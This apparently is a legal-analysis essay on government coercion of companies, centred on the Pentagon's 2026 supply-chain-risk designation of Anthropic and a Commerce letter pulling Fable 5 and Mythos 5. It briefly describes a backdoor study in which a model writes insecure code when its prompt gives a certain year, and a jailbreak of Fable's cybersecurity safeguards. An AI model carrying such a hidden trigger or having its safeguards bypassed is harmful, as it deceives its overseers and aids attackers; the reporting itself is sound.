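In cases about informal pressure, judges have had to decide when a request is really a threat. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned its own duty to recommend prosecutions. Police then visited the distributor to ask what it had done, and it stopped selling the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that this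 was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly ignore an official's "thinly veiled threats". The publishers could sue even though the commission had written only to their distributor.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that, after a school shooting in 2018, she told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to cut ties with the NRA. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Vullo's alleged conduct, if proven, was unlawful coercion. When judging whether an official coerced a company, courts should consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company understood the words as a threat, and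 whether the official mentioned consequences.

The ruling distinguishes coercion from persuasion. Vullo could criticise the NRA and prosecute real insurance violations, some of which the insurers admitted, but she could not use her enforcement power to suppress the NRA's advocacy. In July 2025 an appeals court still dismissed the NRA's claim for damages, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make Vullo personally liable.

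A month after *Vullo*, the Court dismissed a much larger claim in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressed platforms to delete posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The justices held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The Court therefore did not decide whether officials had coerced the platforms. The plaintiffs could not trace particular deletions to particular officials, because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that at least one user had shown the connection.

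A customer left off OpenAI's list for GPT-5.6 would have similar difficulties. It would have to prove that officials, not OpenAI, had excluded it, and a court could order little once the model was on general sale. OpenAI could more easily trace its own loss to the officials' request. But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech.

### Retaliation by executive order: the law firms

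On 6 March 2025 President Trump signed an order against Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and challenged election laws. The order suspended the security clearances of everyone at the firm and restricted its employees' access to federal buildings and officials. It also directed agencies to make their contractors disclose any business with Perkins Coie and to end contracts on which the firm worked. The firm's fifteen largest clients, which supplied almost a quarter of its revenue, all held government contracts or subcontracts. Within days, several clients left or considered leaving.

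In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia permanently blocked the order on 2 May. A plaintiff alleging retaliation must show that the Constitution protects what it said or did, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. Causation was easy to prove because the order listed the firm's clients and lawsuits among its reasons. Howell found that the order's remaining reason, alleged racial discrimination in hiring, was a pretext for punishing the firm's statements in favour of diversity.

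Howell cited other firms' concessions as evidence that the orders could deter speech. Trump revoked a similar order against Paul Weiss after seven days, when the firm promised political neutrality in choosing clients and the equivalent of $40 million in free legal work. Skadden and Willkie Farr negotiated deals before Trump had issued any order against them. In Howell's view, the published terms only postponed the threat of an order. Her reasoning could help an AI company that refuses a deal, because its competitors' concessions may be evidence of coercion.

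The government's strongest defence was that the President controls security clearances and that judges are not competent to second-guess him. Howell accepted this for expert decisions about individuals, but the order suspended the clearances of about 24 people without examining any of them. It justified the suspension by "the national interest", a term the government's lawyer could not define, and it did not mention national security. None of them had worked on the disputed research for the Clinton campaign.

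Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey also sued over similar orders and won. In *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that every court to consider such an order had found grave constitutional violations and blocked it in full. In August 2026, a California federal judge reached a similar conclusion about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, ruling that it was retaliation for public criticism, according to *Law360's Legal Lions Of The Week* (Penton, 2026).

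The government appealed the four law firm rulings. On 2 March 2026 it told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop the appeals, but it reversed that decision within 24 hours (Bloomberg Government, *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*). The judges heard argument on 14 May and apparently had not ruled by 19 November. That day the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, said the administration might go to the Supreme Court if it lost (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*). The same week, a judge ordered the White House to produce its records on the orders and the deals (Knezevich, 2026, *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals*).

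### A statute that names a company: TikTok

Congress can also single out a company if the law is not a bill of attainder. A company challenging a law on this ground must show that the law targets it and that the burden amounts to punishment. Judges compare the burden with historical punishments such as banishment and confiscation. They also ask whether the burden reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether legislators intended to punish. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that barred federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, reasoning that Congress was trying to protect government networks.

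An April 2024 statute named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim that the law was a bill of attainder, because ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling and the law was meant to prevent future harm. The Supreme Court heard only the First Amendment argument and unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The justices accepted that Congress had good reason to stop China from obtaining data on 170 million American users. They added that TikTok's size and foreign control justified treating it differently from other apps, and that their ruling was narrow.

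The law took effect two days later, but the government did not enforce it. The statute allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. On 20 January Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He kept renewing the instruction until ByteDance handed most of TikTok's American business to a new venture a year later. The attorney general wrote to companies such as Apple and Google to assure them that they would face no liability. The statute sets penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or as much as $850 billion for 170 million users.

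Congress passed the TikTok law, the President signed it and the Supreme Court upheld it, so its legal authority was about as secure as it could be. The executive branch still replaced the law's deadline with a series of private assurances, much as Commerce replaced the AI Diffusion Rule with a press release. Hardly anyone could show the injury needed to sue over the decision not to enforce the TikTok law.

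### Withdrawal before judgment

Companies have waited very different lengths of time for help from a court.

| Company | Government action | First effective relief | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel companies | Seizure of mills, 8 April 1952 | Supreme Court judgment | 8 weeks |
| Ralls | Order to sell, 28 September 2012 | Right to see unclassified evidence | 21 months |
| Xiaomi | Designation, 14 January 2021 | Temporary block | 8 weeks |
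| Perkins Coie | Executive order, 6 March 2025 | Temporary block on much of the order | 6 days |

While a company waits for a ruling, the government can withdraw its action and ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot. The State Department did this to United States Ordnance, an arms maker whose export applications it had been refusing as a matter of policy. The company sued in 2005, lost before the trial judge and appealed. In April 2007 the department wrote that it would end the policy in 14 days and consider each application separately. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit then dismissed the appeal and vacated the trial court's ruling (*United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State*, 2007). The company could apply for licences again, but the court left open whether the APA applies to refusals of arms export licences, so the next exporter in the same position had no precedent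 to use.

Defense Distributed waited much longer. In 2012 it posted files online for printing plastic guns, and in May 2013 the State Department warned that this might be an illegal export of technical data. The company took the files down and sued in 2015. The department settled in 2018 and approved the files for release, but the dispute continued, and in November 2020 the company brought the department into a second lawsuit. By then a new rule had moved control of most such files to the Commerce Department, although another court was temporarily blocking the transfer. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the claims for an injunction as moot because Commerce, which now regulated the files, was not a defendant. Ten years after the first warning, no court had finally decided whether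 the First Amendment allowed the government to restrict the files. The same question could arise over a developer that posts a model's weights.

Judges make an exception to dismissal when a defendant stops the challenged conduct only to escape a ruling. The Texas judge did not apply it, because the State Department had adopted its new rule ten months before joining the case. He also followed earlier decisions that presume the government acts in good faith. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court made dismissal harder to obtain. The FBI had removed a man from its No Fly List and promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The justices unanimously let his case continue, because the promise did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again.

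The government can sometimes end a lawsuit by withdrawing the action being challenged. The D.C. Circuit held that withdrawing a memo that had frozen federal grants made the lawsuit over it moot, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*. A claim for damages would survive a withdrawal, but federal law makes it hard to obtain money from the government for a regulatory mistake. An AI company that lost a month of sales to an unlawful order that was later withdrawn may therefore recover nothing.

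### Italy and China

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. It cited a breach ten days earlier that had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, along with missing age checks and doubts about the legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users and negotiated. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made a set of changes, and the service returned at the end of the month. Complying probably restored the service sooner than suing would have.

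The Garante kept investigating and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI challenged. In March 2025 a judge suspended payment on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, in *OpenAI OpCo, LCC contro Garante per protezione dei dati personali* (2026), annulled the fine because the Garante no longer had authority over the case.

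Under EU data protection law, a company with its European base in one member state normally answers to that state's regulator for data processing that affects people across the EU. OpenAI had no European base when ChatGPT launched, so Italy's regulator, the Garante, could open its own case. In February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that base. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before then. The judge disagreed, saying that any unfinished case had to move to Ireland because otherwise a court would have to examine the violations just to determine which regulator had jurisdiction. Other national regulators had already sent their files to Dublin.

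The judgment did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled fine was Europe's only final enforcement action on generative AI under the GDPR. Ireland's regulator can take up the allegations, although PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that critics call it slow. The judgment also does not prevent another emergency ban, because a national regulator may still take provisional measures it considers urgent.

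China's best-known actions against technology companies never faced a comparable test in court. Ant Group, the payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma, was about to raise more than $34 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history. On 24 October 2020, Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech. They summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange stopped the flotation the next day. Regulators had a serious concern, because Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while banks carried nearly all the risk. But because of the timing, many observers saw the decision as punishment for the speech. Ant restructured its business and in 2023 accepted a fine of about $1 billion.

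The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later China's internet regulator stopped it from registering new users, citing national security, and then had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores. A year later the regulator fined Didi about $1.2 billion, partly under two data laws that had taken effect after the ban. It said Didi's practices had created serious security risks but kept the details secret.

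Chinese law lets companies sue agencies, and some win. Ant and Didi did not sue, and Didi publicly accepted its fine. Without a lawsuit, neither could publicly test whether its regulator's stated reasons were the real ones.

### Deference to national-security claims

American judges defer most when officials predict what a foreign power or a dangerous product might do. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court gave substantial weight to the government's informed judgment that China could misuse Americans' data, and therefore did not require proof that China had already done so. The Court did not rely on the classified evidence that the government had filed. Frontier AI cases would be similar, since the government will usually be arguing about an attack that has not happened yet.

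A weak case for a prediction can still succeed in court if part of it is sound. In September 2025 a judge rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons for listing the drone maker DJI as a Chinese military company, but upheld the listing on the remaining reasons. *Xiaomi* therefore protects companies only when the government's evidence is thin. An agency that tests a model, records the results and explains them would probably win an argument about the model's danger, even if outside experts disagreed.

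Judges are much more willing to examine whether officials had legal power, followed a fair procedure or acted from a forbidden motive, because they can do this without deciding how dangerous the company is. The law firm appeals will test whether that holds for security clearances. The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that courts could not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance even if he had revoked it over race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. That argument has some support in a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which kept an employment board from reviewing the reasons for denying a clearance. If the appeals court agrees, a president could punish an AI company for its speech by revoking the clearances its staff need for classified work, and the company could not challenge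 the revocations in court.

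## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 two federal courts considered largely the same events and disagreed about whether officials had punished Anthropic for its speech. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then excluded Anthropic from its systems and from work that contractors do for the department. A California judge ruled for Anthropic in August. In September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government under a different statute, so the exclusion is still in force.

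### The contract and the two refusals

Most of the facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) are undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

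Anthropic limits what customers do with Claude by training the model to refuse some requests and by having customers accept a usage policy. The department's policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions existed only in the written policy. Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing it.

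In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

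The department answered that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier for permission during an operation, even if Anthropic meant the proposal as flexibility.

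### From an ultimatum to two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, the department would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

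At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Department of War would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

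Michael finished a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts, and on 3 March Hegseth made separate designations under Section 3252 and FASCSA. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the determination behind the FASCSA designation until 19 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

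### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

Congress passed what is now Section 3252 after warnings that suppliers could plant counterfeit parts or malicious code in military systems. It passed FASCSA in 2018.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
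| What the government can protect | National security systems, such as weapons and intelligence systems | Information technology more generally |
| Alternatives | The Secretary must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond, which the Secretary can postpone in urgent cases |
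| Where the company sues | A district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to choose targets unless a human approves, and tells the Pentagon so. Under Section 3252, the government would have to show that the developer might act as an adversary and that an openly announced refusal resembles sabotage. Under FASCSA, the developer is obviously a "person", its training shapes the product's design, and the refusal denies the military a function. The government therefore wins if "manipulate" means only to shape or control something, but loses if it implies deceit or hostility.

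### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the two posts and the Section 3252 designation. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the statute lets the government treat an American company this way. The injunction restored the situation that existed before the posts but did not require the department to use Claude. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but never asked for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

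On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all its claims. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial where the important facts are not in dispute.

Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not open disagreements about contract terms. The government argued that Anthropic's hostile public statements showed it might turn to sabotage, but she found nothing to support that claim. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic presented uncontested evidence that a deployed model does not change and that Anthropic cannot access it. The department also tests each new model before using it.

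The government then relied on the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. This is possible in principle. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write insecure code when its prompt gave a particular year, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models. Its only remaining reason for treating Anthropic differently was that it distrusted the company.

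Lin also found that the department had skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his six identical letters did not mention any.

Lin also found that the department had violated due process, because it had shown no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. She relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit held that Hesai, like Ralls, should have had a chance to answer the unclassified evidence before the government acted. A reply from Anthropic could have corrected the department's mistake about remote access.

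The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth ban contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic, as his post had done, and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote. Lin still treated the ban as a binding decision, because Hegseth had issued it "effective immediately" and had never withdrawn it. The post also failed Fuller's requirement of clarity, because contractors had to guess whether to follow Hegseth's words or the government's later explanation of them.

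Lin then applied much the same retaliation test the law firms had met. Amodei's public statements were protected speech, and the punishment came the day after his refusal. In the memo, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions had existed for two years without anyone in the department calling them a supply-chain risk. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, but Lin found it had not proved this.

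Courts give the government more freedom to respond to the speech of its employees and contractors than to the speech of the public. The government claimed that freedom as a customer choosing a supplier. Lin answered that this freedom covers ending a contract or refusing a new one, but not ordering other companies to shun Anthropic. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the standard more lenient to the government.

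Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown that a president clearly cannot tell agencies to stop using a product. But the order still failed because it was retaliatory and gave Anthropic no chance to respond.

Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive set aside, and to a permanent injunction against the agencies that had taken part. She refused to delay the injunction even for a week. Officials could still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

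### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) had taken a different view of the urgency, refusing on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case was pending. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI in wartime. The court did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but it expedited the case.

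Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said at the argument on 19 May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that even without the rhetoric and the fear of remote shutdown, the government would still be worried about an unpredictable model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

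On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In his majority opinion, as summarised by the National Law Review, Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of FASCSA when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. The statute refers to sabotage and malice, but he reasoned that this did not make a bad motive necessary for every kind of manipulation. He accepted that Lin had reasonably found no such motive, but said that this mattered only under Section 3252, which is worded more narrowly. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

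Anthropic had also argued that the department could have ended the contract without the stigma of a designation. Katsas replied that ending it for the same stated reasons would have been just as stigmatising. He also held that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and uncertain review of each system that used Claude. Katsas doubted that the designation had done much damage, because Anthropic's valuation had since reportedly risen above $900 billion. Lin had given little weight to similar evidence, because her injunction was protecting the company by then. However, her injunction did not cover the FASCSA designation, so Anthropic had prospered with part of the exclusion in force.

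On due process, the majority found that a chance to object afterwards was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. It treated some missed steps as harmless, reasoning that taking them would not have changed Hegseth's decision. This test is worrying because officials can meet it most easily when they have already made up their minds. Lin had rejected a similar argument on the ground that better information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

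The majority found no retaliation because it saw no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. In its view, the department acted because Anthropic would not accept the "all lawful uses" term. The department had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy for AI safety without retaliating. It had also kept pursuing a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI.

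Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" covers only deceptive or intentionally subversive manipulation. She read the phrase in light of the hostile acts listed before it, as courts often do with a general phrase at the end of a list. For example, if a sign bans "knives, guns and other items" from a courtroom, visitors can still bring umbrellas. She warned that under the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even if the restriction is lawful and applied in good faith.

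Henderson's reading gives "sabotage" and "maliciously" more separate meaning, because nearly every malicious change to a product is also a manipulation in the majority's sense. But Congress's choice of words supports the majority, because it used "any person" and "manipulate" in FASCSA when it could have copied the narrower wording of Section 3252.

The ruling has consequences well beyond AI. The National Law Review notes that, under the majority's reading, a software company could count as a risk if it can send out updates or cut off a customer for not paying. Practically every AI developer would also count, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, but the court accepted those findings here without requiring a close look at the alternatives.

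### The evidence of motive

The courts disagreed about retaliation partly because they reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the formal FASCSA designation, while Lin also reviewed the two posts, which contained most of the insults and the widest bans. The different wording of the two statutes cannot explain the disagreement, because the First Amendment applies to both designations.

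The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the negotiations. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here." Katsas thought that a department determined to punish Anthropic's speech would have stopped negotiating. Lin thought the same of a department afraid of sabotage, and added that officials might have been willing to make a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic publicly. She also pointed to the government's later interest in Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. According to news reports in April, the NSA, part of the Department of War, had begun deploying it.

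Michael's email also fits a simpler explanation, that the department used the designations as leverage to get the clause it wanted. That would weaken Anthropic's retaliation claim, because the department would have been targeting the company's negotiating position and not its speech. It would also weaken the government's claim that national security required removing Claude, since signing a contract would not make an opaque model more transparent.

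### Refusing to buy and excluding a supplier

The government's case starts from every customer's freedom to refuse a product whose maker limits its use. The military has better reasons than most customers to insist on this freedom. Elected leaders, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for how a war is fought, and officers cannot inspect a model to find out which requests it will refuse. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty about a supplier the military depends on. Ending only the department's direct contract would also have left Claude inside products that other contractors supply.

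Anthropic does not dispute that the department may choose another supplier, and it offered to help with the change. It objects to the government restricting other companies as well. The FASCSA designation controls which tools those companies use in their work for the department, and Hegseth's post purported to control their entire business with Anthropic. The department has a strong interest in what a missile's software contains, but a much weaker one in whether a contractor's lawyers use Claude to summarise a lease.

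Ordinary procurement law already lets the government exclude untrustworthy suppliers through suspension and debarment. This process gives the company notice and a chance to respond, and it restricts subcontracts as well as direct contracts. The government told Lin that its ordinary powers could not deal with the risk from subcontractors, but Michael did not mention the problem in his memo.

Procurement can set AI policy without a statute or public comment. Hegseth's January instruction changed the terms for every developer that wants to sell AI services to the department. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon's clause pushes developers to give up their own limits on lawful military uses, whereas state laws on frontier AI push them to control dangerous uses of their models. After the September decision, a developer that refuses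 the clause may lose business with defence contractors as well as its contract with the department.

Anthropic's usage policy is not a good substitute for legislation either, because no voter approved it and Anthropic can change it at any time. Congress could reduce the conflict by legislating on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Any use Congress prohibited would fall outside the Pentagon's "lawful use" clause, so the developer would have less reason to write its own rule against it.

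### Contractors and the litigation in December 2026

| Measure | What it prohibited | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Lin's injunction bars the agencies that took part from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post | All commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic | Ruled unlawful |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic products in national security systems | Ruled unlawful |
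| FASCSA designation | Anthropic products in the department's systems and in contractors' work for it | In force |

The government's actions affected contractors immediately. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In April the administration was reportedly letting contractors continue to use Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*.

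The FASCSA ban now reaches contractors through a standard contract clause, changes to existing contracts, and requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. The clause forbids using a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". An engineer who uses Claude to write code for a Pentagon system clearly breaches it. It is much less clear whether the same company breaches it by handling its invoices with an accounting tool that runs on Claude. The National Law Review predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic's products entirely because they cannot be sure what the clause covers. For those companies, the designation would have much the same effect as the ban in Hegseth's post, which the government admits was unlawful.

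On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It also said the ruling conflicts with the court's precedents on due process. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who filed in support (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

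The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That seems hard to reconcile with the majority's reading of "manipulate", which could affect most of the government's software suppliers. The full court apparently had not decided by the start of December. If it denies the request, Anthropic will have 90 days to petition the Supreme Court.

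The National Law Review reported no further action in the California case after Lin's permanent injunction. The government's appeal of her March preliminary injunction was still on hold in August. A permanent injunction normally replaces a preliminary one, though, so the government would have to appeal the August judgment to reverse her main findings. The two sides do not appear to have settled. Even if Anthropic wins in both courts, the department will still be free not to buy Claude.

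## The export-control letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon's measures left Anthropic free to sell Claude to the public, but in June 2026 a Commerce Department letter cut off all but a few users from the company's two newest models for nearly three weeks. Commerce relied on export-control law, which mainly governs what Americans send abroad. The government had never used that law to restrict access to an AI model.

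### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block most cybersecurity requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes in a recent test to write an exploit (working attack code) for an already disclosed Windows flaw.

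Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was concerned about the hacking ability of every company's frontier models.

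At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 pm it had shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

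On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, the permission covered their foreign employees. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable returned on 1 July. Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. That order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who used the technology, since they could check a list of organisations but not millions of Fable account holders.

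### What officials and Anthropic say happened

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, made the government's case on X the day after the letter. He wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that he also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

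Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also reports an official's claim that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Another person close to the company said that Anthropic had told officials about the planned launch several times and that they had not objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the jailbreak as narrow and the results as minor. The company later reported that all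 eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

These accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic argued that the finding did not justify a recall, which fits the officials' claim that it declined to withdraw the model. The claim that it refused to fix the flaw is harder to assess. A developer could hardly train and test a new safeguard in 90 minutes, but Anthropic could have paused access while it worked on one, as the officials wanted. Anthropic did produce a new safeguard before the models returned.

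The main factual dispute is how much danger the jailbreak created. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the answer. Anthropic has some outside support from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Anthropic also says that researchers at Commerce's own AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This does not settle the dispute, because strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap.

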